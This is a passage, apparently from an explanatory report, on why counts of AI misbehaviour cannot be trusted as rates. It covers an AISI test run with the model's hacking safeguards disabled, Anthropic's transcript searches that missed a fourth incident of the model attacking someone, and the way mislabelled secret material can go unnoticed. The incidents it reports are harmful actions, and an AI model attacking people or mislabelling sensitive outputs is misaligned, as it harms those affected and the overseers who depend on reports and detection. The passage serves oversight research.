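None of the three figures can be used to predict how often a model would misbehave in an office. AISI deliberately left internet access on and disabled the model's safeguards against hacking, and it tested the model that Anthropic considers its worst in this respect. Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts where the model had no opportunity to attack anybody, and looked only for incidents about as serious as the ones it already knew about. The AISI figure is also imprecise, because nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

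Searches also miss cases. If a search finds *k* cases and catches a fraction *c* of those that exist, the true number is about *k*/*c*, but *c* is usually unknown. By July, Anthropic's first search had found three incidents, and nobody could have known then what fraction of the total that was. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, in which the model had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the first search had caught at most three quarters of the incidents.

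All these counts concern harmful actions. Measuring label accuracy would require taking a random sample of outputs, including the many that caused no trouble, and comparing each label with the output's true sensitivity. Incident reports cover only cases where someone noticed a problem. The Copilot bug came to light because users could see a summary that shouldn't have existed, and the false tip came to light because Anthropic had kept the log. If a model marks a Secret memo Unclassified and the recipient quietly keeps it, there may be no incident to report.
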